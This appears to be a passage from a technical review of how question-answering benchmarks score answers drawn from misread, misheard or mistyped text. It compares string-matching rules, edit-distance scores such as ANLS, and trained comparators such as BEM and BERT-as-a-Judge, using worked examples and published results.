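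Human performance on the same task shows how much of a drop is unavoidable. *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice systems, includes 96 recordings in which a background voice gives the needed information while a foreground voice competes with it. The researchers remixed them at seven levels. People recovered the information 98.5% of the time when the background voice was 8 decibels louder than the foreground, and 15.5% when it was 8 decibels quieter. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 62.5% to 15.6%. No scoring method is to blame at the hardest level, because people usually couldn't recover the information either. At the easiest level, Gemini did much worse than people.

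In the benchmark's human study, a language-model judge agreed with human raters on 83% of 869 yes-or-no decisions, and pairs of human raters agreed with each other on 79% of 482. These are overall figures, but the decomposition needs agreement at each noise level, because a judge that becomes stricter as answers get messier would produce a false drop, just as exact match would.

In *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Typographical Noise in Yorùbá QA*, Okewunmi, James and Fajemila (2025) altered between 10% and 40% of the characters in questions in English and in Yorùbá, a West African language. A language model rated the answers from 1 to 5, with no human marking. At 40% noise, GPT-4o's rating for comprehension in Yorùbá fell by more than half, but that noise is extreme and would leave only about 8% of five-letter words intact. They also used BERTScore to compare each model's answers to the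 noisy questions with its own answers to the clean ones, which measures how much the answers changed, not whether they were wrong.

*An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models* (2025) grades speech recognisers with a method that has the same limitation. A language model writes questions about a text, answers them once from the correct text and once from the transcript, and then decides whether each pair of answers is the same. This avoids string matching and stored reference answers. But the method counts a loss when the answer from the correct text is wrong and the one from the transcript is right, and a success when both are wrong in the same way.

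### The experiment that would separate the two causes

The missing design is not complicated:

1. Have one system answer the same questions from clean text and from damaged text.
2. Show every answer to people who don't know which text it came from, with the question and the clean source in front of them.
3. Have them mark each answer as right, right but misspelt, or wrong.
4. Compute A, s and f separately for the clean and the damaged text, for each scoring method.

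The third step lets readers who disagree about "Bürgermeistet" each use their own definition of accuracy. When f is near 0, the change in score splits into two factors, the change in accuracy and the change in the acceptance rate. In the invented example at the start of this section, accuracy fell to 0.9 of its clean value and the acceptance rate to 0.8, and 0.9 × 0.8 gives the observed 0.72. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied effects add up, about a third of that drop came from lower accuracy and two-thirds from the scoring.

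Detecting a fall in s from 0.75 to 0.60 would not take many answers. With 500 questions, the fall would be more than four times its standard error. With 100 questions, it would be about twice its standard error, which is borderline.

Nobody seems to have run the whole design on short answers from damaged text. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, come closest. They gave four models, including GPT-5.2, the same tasks in clean English, with typing errors, in the style of a learner of English, and with both changes at once. They had people check whether the altered prompts still asked for the same thing. On two of the six benchmarks, they also compared automatic verdicts with human ones under each condition, which shows whether s and f change with noise.

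But those two benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaFarm, consist of open-ended chatbot requests with no short reference answer to match, and the noise is in the prompt, not in a source text. On the benchmarks that do have fixed answers, Liu and colleagues limited responses to 100 tokens and counted any response that a program couldn't parse as wrong. A model that used its first sentences to discuss the typos could reach the limit before answering and be marked wrong, which would again be a fall in s that looks like a fall in A.

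The easiest way to measure how much of the drop comes from the scoring method would be to grade existing outputs by hand. One model's answers to the 875 English questions in MultiOCR-QA, from both clean and raw text, make 1,750 answers to grade. Kamalloo and colleagues graded nearly that many by hand in their study of clean text.

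## Do looser string rules fix the problem?

Marking 1,750 answers by hand is slow, so researchers who worry about false rejections usually loosen the string rule instead. They add references, write patterns, look for the reference inside a longer answer, or count letters instead of words. These methods still compare strings without using the question. Each accepts the kind of correct answer it was designed for but rejects most other correct answers. Most also accept wrong answers that exact match would reject.

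### More reference answers

The simplest repair keeps exact match and lengthens the list of references. In *What's in a Name?*, the researchers looked up each reference in Freebase, a large database of facts, and added every other name it gave for the same thing. For TriviaQA they used alternative names from Wikipedia, which come with the dataset. They then scored a system that searches Wikipedia for its answers, once with the original references and once with the longer lists:

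| Question set | References per question | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.7 → 13.0 | 34.9 → 36.4 |
| TriviaQA | 1.0 → 14.0 | 49.9 → 54.7 |
| SQuAD, without the passages | 1.0 → 5.6 | 18.9 → 19.6 |

TriviaQA gained most because 93% of its answers are names of people, places and other entities. On Natural Questions, eleven extra references per question added only 1.5 points. Kamalloo and colleagues found that human marking added 13 points for DPR, a similar system, on a sample of Natural Questions, so the extra names probably recovered about a tenth of the points lost under exact match. They also found that 9.3% of the correct answers that exact match rejected were other forms of a name, which fits this estimate. Databases of names seldom help with dates, quantities or ordinary phrases.

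Longer lists accept few wrong answers in practice. From each dataset, the researchers checked 50 answers that the extra names had changed from wrong to right, and they judged 145 of the 150 correct. The lists themselves had more errors. In a separate check of training examples, 16 of 50 from SQuAD were wrong. One question asked in which French city a torch relay started, and the list gave "France" as another name for "Paris". Another asked for the nickname of Everton football club, and the list would have accepted "Everton F. C." for "the people's club".

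Huang collected synonyms from Wikipedia by pairing link text with the title of the linked article. The strictest version has about 3.2 million pairs. Two annotators found only 2% of the labels wrong in a sample of 50 pairs, but half of those were random mismatches, which are easy to label correctly, so the check covered only 25 synonym pairs.

Alias lists are still in use, though not always with exact match. *Return or Revise?* (2026) gives the list to a language-model judge, which can also accept variants not on the list.

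### Patterns

A regular expression is a template in which parts of the text may vary. For example, `mousso[nu]` matches both "mousson" and "moussou". If the script ignores case and looks for this pattern anywhere in the answer, it accepts all five correct candidates in the Mayor Mousson example and rejects "Mayor Wyss", but it also accepts "Madame Mousson" and "anyone but Mousson". The pattern accepts every correct candidate only because its writer already knew which letter the scanner would misread. Somebody has to write a pattern for every question and guess the variants in advance.

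On the 2002 TREC questions, whose reference answers are patterns, automatic scores were 9.9 points below human marking, compared with 24 points for exact match on Natural Questions. Cleaner questions may explain part of the difference, since Kamalloo and colleagues' two markers disagreed on 8% of the TREC answers and 13.6% of the Natural Questions answers.

Pattern matching still ranked the wrong system first. A heavily engineered program from the original contest scored 88.1%, ahead of every modern system, but human markers scored both versions of InstructGPT two to three points higher than that program.

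### Containment

Containment, which marks an answer correct if the reference appears anywhere in it, suits chatbots because they tend to answer in sentences. In Kamalloo and colleagues' data, 10.1% of the correct answers that exact match rejected were explanations that contained the reference, so containment would mark them correct.

With "Mayor Mousson" as the only reference, containment accepts only one of the five correct candidates, the full sentence. If "Mousson" is also a reference, it accepts four and rejects only the misspelling. So containment works best with the shortest reference that still identifies the answer, but short references are the easiest to match by accident. For example, character-by-character matching finds "12" inside "1912".

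Adding words to an answer never lowers its containment score. An answer that lists every mayor in the canton passes, and so does "It was not Mayor Mousson". Containment roughly checks that the answer has the reference's information. Bulian and colleagues' definition also requires that the answer add nothing misleading, which containment does not check.

### Synonym sets

Another repair keeps F1 but lets different words match. *HIVMedQA* (Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions about HIV care. A program picked out the medical terms in the model's answer and the reference answer, looked up synonyms for each term, and matched two terms if their sets of synonyms overlapped. The researchers tried three sources of synonyms: the clinical vocabulary SNOMED CT, the general dictionary WordNet, and a list that GPT-4o wrote from the reference answers. They also reduced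 words to their dictionary forms, so that "diagnosed" would match "diagnosis".

To compare the versions, they had GPT-4o reword the reference answers without changing the meaning, so a perfect metric would score every rewording 1. Plain F1 averaged 0.47. SNOMED CT raised that to 0.49 and the other two sources to 0.50. The best version, which used GPT-4o's synonyms with dictionary forms, reached only 0.53.

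Real answers did worse, mostly because they were longer. One reference answer was "Cryptosporidium parvum is the most likely causal organism." Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed the patient's symptoms and test results before naming Cryptosporidium, and scored 0.15. It left out the species, so a strict examiner might deduct some credit, but not 85%. Llama 3.1-8B also scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.20 to 0.17, although a language-model judge rated Claude much higher on every measure of medical skill.

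Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues chose the version that scored correct answers highest, but did not measure how much it raised the scores of wrong ones. Synonyms can raise those scores too. If the dictionary equates "burgomaster" with "mayor", the correct answer "Burgomaster Mousson" rises from 0.5 to 1, and the wrong answer "Burgomaster Wyss" rises from 0 to 0.5.

### Fuzzy matching

The rules so far do little about misspellings unless someone has foreseen them. Fuzzy matching compares two strings character by character and accepts the candidate if their similarity passes a threshold. A common measure of similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the strings' combined length. "Mayor Moussou" and "Mayor Mousson" have 13 characters each and share 12, so their similarity is 24 ÷ 26, or 0.92.

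Colakoglu and colleagues used this kind of measure with a threshold of 0.8 on fields that language models had extracted from scanned forms. Averaged over three models, the F1 score over whole fields (not words) was 0.650 with exact match, 0.676 with containment and 0.733 with fuzzy matching. At 0.8, fuzzy matching would accept "Mayor Moussou" and reject the other five candidates, including "Mayor Wyss" at 0.70. Fuzzy matching therefore handles misreadings well but is nearly useless for other mismatches.

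They hand-checked only answers that exact match had rejected and a looser rule had accepted. They report a precision, the share of those acceptances that were right, of 0.984 for the 91 fuzzy matches and 1.0 for the 37 containment matches. The first figure is slightly off, since one error in 91 would give 0.989 and two would give 0.978. Their recall of 1.0 for both rules follows from how they chose the sample.

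The precision depends on a generous definition of a correct answer. Colakoglu and colleagues sorted the mismatches into seven categories and counted only one as an error, the one where the model picked the wrong value although the right one was available. In one case the correct date was "1992-04-21" and the model wrote "1992-04-24", which they said was not in the document. They classed this as a hallucination but still accepted it. The two dates share nine of ten characters, so their similarity is 0.9. Accepting the wrong date would be an error for an archive that needs to know when a form was filed.

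### ANLS, the score for misread text

Average normalized Levenshtein similarity (ANLS) gives partial credit instead of a pass or fail. Biten, Tito and colleagues (2019) designed it in *Scene Text Visual Question Answering* for questions about text in photographs, such as shop signs and labels. A system may find the right sign but misread a letter, and they wanted such an answer to lose only a little credit.

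The Levenshtein distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The score for one candidate and one reference takes two steps:

NL = Levenshtein distance ÷ length of the longer string

s = 1 − NL if NL is below 0.5, otherwise 0

When a question has several references, the candidate keeps its highest s, and ANLS is the average of these scores over all questions. In one of Biten and colleagues' examples, the reference is "kia" and a system read "kin". One edit in three characters gives 0.67. The usual scripts ignore case but count spaces. The PyPI page for the *ANLS* Python package has an example with the references "Coca Cola" and "Coca Cola Company". The candidate "CocaCola" scores 0.89 against the first and would have a similarity of only 0.47 to the second, so it gets 0.89.

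Biten and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.5 to separate two kinds of mistake. They reasoned that a system has picked the wrong piece of text if at least half of its answer is wrong, and has probably picked the right piece but misread it if less is wrong. *ICDAR 2019 Competition on Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2019) and *InfographicVQA* (2021) repeat the argument.

ANLS works well for the problem it was built for. The system from earlier, which copies perfectly from a text in which each character is wrong with probability c, has an ANLS of about 1 − c, whatever the length of the answer. With one wrong character in twenty, an answer of two five-letter words averages about 0.95, compared with 0.60 on exact match and 0.77 on F1. With one in ten, it averages 0.90, compared with 0.35 and 0.59. The acceptance rate hardly falls as the text gets worse, so a drop in ANLS is better evidence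 that the system has become less accurate.

The Mayor Mousson candidates, which exact match rejected and F1 mostly scored at 0.5, show the drawback of looser string rules. The reference has 13 characters, counting the space.

| Candidate | Right? | Edits | Longer string | 1 − NL | ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor Moussou | yes, misspelt | 1 | 13 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Mayor Wyss | no | 5 | 13 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
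| Burgomaster Mousson | yes | 8 | 19 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Mousson | yes | 6 | 13 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| The report was read by Mayor Mousson | yes | 23 | 36 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Mousson, Mayor | yes | 11 | 14 | 0.21 | 0 |

The looser rule fixes the misspelling, but an answer naming the wrong man now outscores four correct answers. The argument for the threshold is that most misreadings stay close to the original string, but a wrong answer can be close too. "Mayor Wyss" passes because six of its ten characters are "Mayor" and a space. Without the title, "Wyss" would score 0 against "Mousson".

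Length affects the scores of correct answers in the same arbitrary way. "Mousson" gets 0.54 when the reference is "Mayor Mousson" but 0 when it is "Bürgermeister Mousson", because the German title is longer. An answer that adds words to the reference gets 0 if it is at least twice as long as the reference.

In one of Biten and colleagues' examples, the question asks for the route of a bus, the reference is "purple route", and one system answered "purple", which would satisfy a passenger. The answer has exactly half of the reference's characters, so NL is 0.5 and the score is 0. *Document Understanding Dataset and Evaluation (DUDE)* (2023), which extended ANLS to unanswerable questions, keeps a similarity of exactly 0.5, so "purple" would score 0.5 there. PyPI's page describes DUDE's rule in words, but prints a formula that gives 0 in this case. Vatsi and colleagues print a version with no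 threshold, under which the full sentence about the mayor would get 0.36.

Partial credit can also change rankings. On the easiest of Biten and colleagues' three tasks, one baseline ignored the question and returned the text it read most confidently. It got 8.9% of answers exactly right, while a system that used the question got 10.5%. But the baseline scored higher on ANLS, 0.145 to 0.135. Some of its extra credit surely came from misreading the right sign, which ANLS is meant to allow for, but the totals don't show how much came from wrong text that happened to look similar to the answer.

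### Numbers that differ by one digit

A wrong year that differs from the reference in one digit, such as "1944" for "1943", takes one edit in four characters and gets 0.75. That is more than "Mousson" gets for naming the right man. Longer answers hide the error better:

| Reference | Candidate | Right? | ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 16, 1911 | June 16, 1909 | no | 0.85 |
| Lauren McGraw Wagner | Laurel McGraw Wagner | no | 0.95 |
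| akele | Akela | yes | 0.80 |
| 1472 km | 1,472 kilometres | yes | 0 |

*ViInfographicVQA* (2025), a benchmark of Vietnamese infographics, describes ANLS as crediting near-matches while penalising answers with the wrong meaning. But ANLS penalises a wrong answer only when it also looks different from the correct one.

*Where is this coming from?* (Nourbakhsh, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) collects such cases from tests on scanned documents and infographics. One question asked which age group uses social media most, and the reference was "18-29 year olds". The wrong answer "18-24 year olds" got 0.93, while the right answer "18-29 group" got 0.53. For the reference "thursday 22 october", "saturday 24 october" got 0.74 and "thursday" got 0. "The date of the letter is August 1, 1983." got 0 because it put the date in a sentence, while "August 1983" got 0.78 although it left out the day.

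Their alternative still scores text by edit distance, but a number must match exactly, apart from changes of scale such as thousands or millions. They combine this with a second score for where on the page the answer appears, which gives some credit to an answer taken from near the right spot.

Three researchers judged pairs of answers that ANLS and the new score ranked in opposite orders, choosing which answer in each pair deserved the higher score. At least two of the three agreed on 180 pairs, and in most of these they sided with the new score. Because the sample contains only pairs on which the scores disagree, it can't show how often ANLS puts answers in the wrong order overall. The new score's exact rule for numbers can also penalize correct answers when the text is noisy. When a model answered "2. 72" for the reference "2.72", the new score gave it 0 because of the stray space. ANLS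 gave it 0.8, and the researchers preferred ANLS in this case.

On the leaderboard of DocVQA, a benchmark of questions about scanned business documents, eight of the top ten entries changed places under the new score. Humans stayed first overall but fell behind two models on numeric answers, partly because people wrote answers such as "about 1,700" for "1,700".

Benchmarks of questions about charts use still other number rules, which *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025) lists. ChartQA accepts any number within 5% of the reference. This suits values that a person reads off an axis but not years, because for a reference of 1943 it would accept any year from 1846 to 2040. ChartQAPro, its successor, therefore requires an exact match for years, keeps the 5% tolerance for other numbers and uses ANLS for most text.

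### ANLS* for lists and forms

Plain ANLS compares one string with another, so it can't fairly score a list of names or a form with several fields. Writing the list out as one string would penalise a correct answer that gives the names in a different order. Peer, Schöpf and colleagues (2025) built on earlier extensions to make ANLS*, which handles both lists and forms.

Their program breaks the reference and the candidate into parts and scores each pair of parts with ANLS. It pairs form fields by name. To pair list items, it uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the pairing with the highest total score. The final score is that total divided by the combined number of pairs and unpaired items in the reference and the candidate.

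Suppose the question is which mayors attended a meeting. The reference list is "Mayor Mousson" and "Mayor Wyss", and a system answers "Mayor Wyss", "Mayor Moussou" and "Mayor Reinhard". These are the scores for each possible pair:

| | Mayor Wyss | Mayor Moussou | Mayor Reinhard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor Mousson | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Mayor Wyss | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0 |

The best pairing matches Mousson with Moussou and Wyss with Wyss, for a total of 1.92, compared with 1.23 if the items are paired in the order given. "Mayor Reinhard" is left over, so the score is 1.92 ÷ 3, or 0.64. Without this invented third mayor, it would be 1.92 ÷ 2, or 0.96.

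ANLS* has the same weaknesses as ANLS on single strings. Peer and colleagues point out that "0.199999999" gets 0 against "0.2" because the metric compares characters, not values. They present ANLS* as a drop-in replacement that leaves existing scores unchanged, but their formula keeps a similarity of exactly 0.5, so "purple" for "purple route" would rise from 0 to 0.5. They used ANLS* to score more than 20 models on seven datasets but did not compare the scores with human marks.

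### The rules side by side

The first four columns of this table show what happens to a correct answer that differs from the reference in the way named, and the last column shows what happens to a wrong number.

| Rule | Spelling damage | Word order | Synonyms | Extra words | Wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with alias lists | rejects | rejects | accepts listed names | rejects | rejects |
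| Patterns | accepts foreseen errors | accepts if the pattern allows it | accepts listed words | accepts if it may match anywhere | rejects if the pattern is tight |
| Containment | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts | mostly rejects, but finds "12" in "1912" |
| F1 with synonym sets | no credit for the damaged word | full marks | full marks for listed words | marks down | credit for the other words |
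| Fuzzy matching at 0.8 | accepts small errors | mostly rejects | mostly rejects | accepts a few | accepts one wrong digit in a full date |
| ANLS | small deduction | mostly 0 | mostly 0 | marks down, 0 at twice the length | 0.75 for one wrong digit in a year |
| ANLS* | as ANLS | ignores the order of list items | as ANLS | also marks down extra items | as ANLS |

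## Can a trained model tell that two answers mean the same?

A string rule can't tell that a burgomaster is a mayor unless someone writes that down. A neural language model learns such connections from its training text, and researchers have used small ones to compare answers since about 2019. Scores that only measure how similar two answers are do badly on short answers. Models trained on labelled pairs to judge whether one answer can stand in for another do much better, though mostly on answers without spelling errors.

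### BERTScore

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, kept the structure of token F1 but let similar words match. The score works like this:

1. Split both answers into tokens. A common word is usually one token, and an unknown word becomes several shorter pieces.
2. Run each answer through a language model such as BERT, which turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector depends on the neighbouring words, so "bank" gets a different one in "river bank" than in "bank loan".
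3. Compare each token in one answer with each token in the other by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way.
4. For each reference token, keep the best match in the candidate. The average of these is the recall.
5. For each candidate token, keep the best match in the reference. The average of these is the precision.
6. Take the harmonic mean, as in token F1.

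The reference "Mayor Mousson" shows what can go wrong. Suppose, using invented cosines, that a word scores 0.95 against itself in a similar short phrase, "Burgomaster" scores 0.85 against "Mayor", and two different surnames score 0.80 against each other. In the full sentence, "Mayor" and "Mousson" score 0.90 each, and the other five words score at most 0.50.

| Candidate | Right? | Recall | Precision | BERTScore |
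|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgomaster Mousson | yes | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mayor Wyss | no | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| The report was read by Mayor Mousson | yes | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The synonym now gets the credit it deserves, but the wrong man is only 0.02 behind and well ahead of the correct sentence.

Two surnames have a high cosine because models like BERT learn by predicting missing words from the words around them, so words that fit the same gaps end up with similar vectors. Li and colleagues found that BERTScore gave high marks to pairs such as "king" and "queen", "left" and "right", and "apple" and "pear". Zhang and colleagues had designed BERTScore for translations and image captions, where correctness doesn't usually depend on a single word.

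They also noticed that the scores fall in a narrow range, so they compute the average score b of a million pairs of random sentences and report (score − b) ÷ (1 − b). If b were 0.60, the three candidates above would get 0.75, 0.69 and 0.33. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but can't change their order, so the answer with the wrong mayor still scores higher than the correct sentence.

In *Pass or Fail?*, Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis (2026) show how little such a score can reveal about a system. They gave four language models open-ended questions from Greek school and university entrance exams, and scored the answers with BERTScore and with a larger language model as examiner. The models' average BERTScores were all between 64 and 71%, while the examiner's marks ranged from 31 to 84%. One completely wrong mathematics answer got a BERTScore of 70%.

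On the school exams, the two methods at least ranked the four models in the same order. On the university exams, BERTScore put Qwen3-32B last and Llama-3.1-8B second, while the examiner put Qwen first and Llama last by a wide margin. The examiner sometimes gave a quarter of the marks for effort, but that can't explain the 45-point gap between those two models. The answers were long, so the study is better evidence about the narrow range than about short names and dates.

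### Training on similarity

BERTScore uses vectors from a model that was not trained to compare answers. In *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021) used a model trained on sentence pairs with similarity ratings. Their score, SAS, comes from a cross-encoder, which takes both answers as one input, joined by a separator, and outputs one number. A bi-encoder instead makes a vector for each answer and compares the vectors. It can store the reference vectors and reuse them, which nearly halves the time, but it was less accurate in most of their tests.

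They labelled pairs of answers as different, roughly similar or equivalent, and measured how well each score followed the labels. These are the correlations, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no relation:

| Answer pairs | Token F1 | BERTScore | SAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, no shared words | 0 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| SQuAD, some shared words | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| NQ-open, no shared words | 0 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
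| NQ-open, some shared words | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.54 |

SAS clearly does better, particularly on answers for which F1 gives no information. For a question about the number of plant species in the Amazon, the reference was "40,000" and the candidate was "tens of thousands". SAS gave 0.55, and the human label corresponds to 0.50.

Every score does worse on NQ-open. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus (2022), in *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics*, point out that the NQ-open labels record whether an answer was true, not whether it resembled the reference. A score computed without the question can't measure whether an answer is true.

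They also examined the cases where SAS and the human labels disagreed, which mostly involved names, synonyms and numbers. SAS correctly gave "the NFL" and "National Football League" a high score, 0.90. But it gave "11" and "eleven" 0.09 in one order and 0.89 in the other. The order doesn't change the meaning, so one of those scores is wrong.

To improve the scoring of names, they built about 40,000 pairs of names of American public figures and trained a bi-encoder on them. Its rank correlation with the labels on NQ-open rose from 0.21 to 0.25 for pairs with no shared words, and from 0.45 to 0.50 for pairs with some shared words. The gain was small, perhaps because SAS itself had supplied many of the training labels and was worst at names.

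### Training on answer equivalence

A similarity score has to rate "rain" and "infrequent rain" as close. Bulian and colleagues instead trained a model, BEM (short for BERT matching), to predict whether human raters would accept the candidate in place of the reference. BEM takes the candidate, the reference and the question, in that order, and outputs a probability, with anything above 0.5 counted as equivalent. They trained it on 9,090 of their rated SQuAD pairs and tested it on 5,831 others. The table gives the share of test pairs on which each method agreed with the raters, first with a pass mark of 0.5 and then with the pass mark that worked best on the training pairs.

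| Method | Pass mark 0.5 | Tuned pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.7% | – |
| BERTScore | 70.3% | 70.9% |
| Token F1 | 76.0% | 82.9% |
| BEM | 89.7% | 89.8% |

Exact match had already rejected every pair in this test, so its 54.7% is the share that the raters also rejected. Tuning the cut-off helped F1 a lot but BERTScore hardly at all, because BERTScore gives right and wrong answers overlapping scores that no cut-off can separate.

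BEM made about 40% fewer mistakes than tuned F1, which is the fair comparison. It had little room to improve, since two raters agreed with each other only 92% of the time.

A version of BEM that treated the two answers symmetrically got 84.6%. This supports Bulian and colleagues' argument that equivalence has a direction.

On answers from one system, XLNet, a model that saw only the two answers agreed with the raters on 89.3% of pairs, and adding the question raised this to 90.7%. The question is needed to judge pairs like "secondary school" and "secondary school teachers". Adding the passage as well lowered the figure to 89.5%. Bulian and colleagues suggest that this happened because few training examples needed the passage, those that did were also hard for the raters and so had less consistent labels, and the passage is long and mostly irrelevant. These differences are small and don't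 show that the passage is useless, since a model trained on more examples like "Queen Bees" might learn to use it.

BEM's total scores also came close to human marking. It put the three SQuAD systems at 84.6, 96.0 and 97.0, where people put them at 83.3, 96.7 and 96.8. It overestimated BiDAF most, because the weakest system gives the most wrong answers that BEM can mistakenly accept. With only one reference, BEM's scores fell by about 4 points and F1's by about 7.5, so a comparator makes up for some of the missing references.

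Bulian and colleagues then checked 300 of BEM's verdicts on answers to NQ-open and agreed with 87% of them. They also warn that BEM generally accepts a candidate that is more specific than the reference. That was harmless for the systems they trained it on, which copied their answers from a passage, but a chatbot can invent the extra detail, such as a middle name or an exact date.

### Quiz rules

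*PEDANTS* adapts rules from the trivia community, which has been judging for decades whether a contestant's answer is close enough. Li and colleagues picked 200 pairs on which BEM and people disagreed, identified the quiz rules that settled them, and turned these into seven rules for text. Well-known aliases count as correct. Dates and numbers must be exact unless the question invites an approximation. An answer can give less detail if it includes the essential part, and more detail if it contradicts nothing. Shared words alone don't make an answer correct, and irrelevant or inaccurate additions make it wrong. A correct answer may also be missing from the list of accepted answers.

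The program is tiny and uses three logistic regressions, which add up weighted features and turn the total into a probability. The first predicts the type of question (who, when, where and so on), and the second predicts which rule applies. The third combines those predictions with the token precision, recall and F1, and with statistics on which words appear, to decide whether the answer is correct. The F1 needed to pass therefore varies with the question type and the rule. "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden" and "2021" for "Jan 20, 2021" both have an F1 of 0.5, but a "who" question with an alias can pass at 0.5 and a "when" question can't.

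Li and colleagues trained the classifiers on BEM's training pairs and examples written by GPT-4, then compared them with other methods on eight datasets. PEDANTS agreed with people more often than a BEM-style model on the datasets with short answers, and less often on those with longer answers. GPT-4 was the best judge, but it took 140 minutes and cost $120 to mark 10,000 answers. The BEM-style model took about five minutes on a graphics card, while PEDANTS took one minute on an ordinary processor and used 5 megabytes of disk space.

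PEDANTS is this small because it stores very little knowledge. If a word wasn't in its training data, it can only check whether both answers contain that word. For example, it can't match "cold" with "chilly".

### Does one answer follow from the other?

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models already trained on this task can mark answers without any training on question answering. In *Revisiting NLI*, Balamurali and Cheng (2025) gave such a model two texts, the question with the candidate answer and the question with the reference answer. The score is the probability that the second text follows from the first. They also tried adding a containment check, and trained a small regression on 5,000 questions to weigh the two signals.

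Testing whether the answer implies the reference suits the problem because extra words don't matter. For example, "The report was read by Mayor Mousson" implies "Mayor Mousson". But a long answer that names Mousson and then says something false about him also implies the reference, so inference, like containment, misses misleading additions.

Three people marked each of the paper's 3,000 answers, which came from five chat models answering 600 questions. The results are below. The last two columns aren't in the paper but follow from its accuracy and F1 figures, which also imply that about 73% of the answers were correct.

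| Method | Accuracy | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1, pass mark 0.5 | 28.5% | 2% | 0% |
| BERTScore | 48.8% | 33% | 9% |
| BEM | 82.3% | 87% | 32% |
| Inference | 83.6% | 81% | 9% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 83.6% | 82% | 13% |
| Inference and containment | 84.5% | 83% | 12% |

A program that accepted every answer would score 73%, far higher than BERTScore or F1. The four methods at the bottom are within about two points of each other on accuracy, but they make different mistakes. BEM accepts nearly a third of the wrong answers, which fits the warning about specific additions, since these chat models wrote much longer answers than BEM had seen in training. The inference model is a better choice than BEM if you want to avoid overrating a bad system, even though it rejects more correct answers.

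The best method is ahead of GPT-4o by only 27 answers out of 3,000. The paper's abstract gives 89.9% for both, but its results table doesn't support that. BEM did best on SQuAD, where its training data came from. On medical exam questions, even the best methods were right only 65 to 74% of the time.

### BERT-as-a-Judge

BEM had 9,090 training pairs because human labelling is slow. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used about a million, labelled by the large language model they had checked against human annotators. They trained EuroBERT, a model with 210 million parameters, to predict the label from the question, the candidate answer and the reference answer. The table shows how often each method agreed with the large model on four reading tests. The string rule extracts the final answer and scores it with ROUGE-L. Qwen and Gemma are general language models, about 60 times the size of EuroBERT,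 prompted for a verdict.

| Test | Among the training tasks? | String rule | Qwen-3 14B | Gemma-3 12B | BERT-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2 | yes | 72.3% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 89.3% |
| HotpotQA | yes | 75.6% | 86.3% | 89.6% | 90.8% |
| CoQA | no | 67.0% | 80.9% | 90.0% | 88.2% |
| DROP | no | 77.0% | 89.5% | 92.5% | 88.2% |

BERT-as-a-Judge beats the string rule on every test, by 11 to 21 points. It also beats the language models on the two tests it had trained on, but loses to Gemma on the two it hadn't. The labels favour it a little, because the same large model labelled both the training data and the test data. If that model tends to reject answers that give only a year, BERT-as-a-Judge will have learned to reject them too and will be marked right, while Qwen and Gemma will be marked wrong for accepting them.

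Leaving out the question lowered scores by 5 points on the reading tests and by almost nothing on multiple choice or mathematics. The effect is larger than in BEM, perhaps because chat models phrase their answers more freely than a system that copies spans.

Training took about 20 GPU hours, and a tenth of the data was enough for multiple choice and mathematics, though not for reading. Marking one answer takes about a fifth of a second on a laptop processor, or a little over half an hour for 10,000 answers. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried to save time by running the string rule first and using the model only when the rule found no final answer. On the reading tests this got 75.2%, barely better than the string rule's 73.0%, because most false rejections there happen when the rule finds the answer but fails to match it, and those answers never reached the model.

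The benchmarks were in English, apart from a translated multiple-choice test with preliminary results, and all had answers that are clearly right or wrong. A version of the model trained on fixed-format answers dropped to 84.3% on free-form reading answers, while one trained on free-form answers got 91.6%. Training data should look like the answers the model will mark, which is a problem for anyone working with scans.

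### Misread, misheard and mistyped answers

None of these comparators was trained on text from a scanner or speech recogniser. BEM is the clearest case, because its candidates and references both come from the same clean Wikipedia passages, so it has probably seen almost no misspelt answers that a person would accept. When two answers in that data differ by one character, the difference usually changes the meaning, as with a plural or a different year.

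It is hard to predict how these models will score a misspelled answer because of the way they read text. BERT splits an unknown word into familiar pieces, so "Moussou" may share its first piece with "Mousson" and end differently, or it may split somewhere else. One wrong letter always lowers an edit-distance score by the same small amount, but it may lower a neural score by almost nothing or a great deal, depending on where the split falls. "Lauren" and "Laurel" are both common names that appear in similar sentences, so a model is likely to score them as similar even though the changed letter makes a different name. With a speech error such as "sight" for "site", the model compares the meaning of the wrong word.

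PEDANTS should have the most trouble with misread words, since they are almost always outside its vocabulary. It then depends on the words the two answers share, as does token F1, the metric it was meant to improve on.

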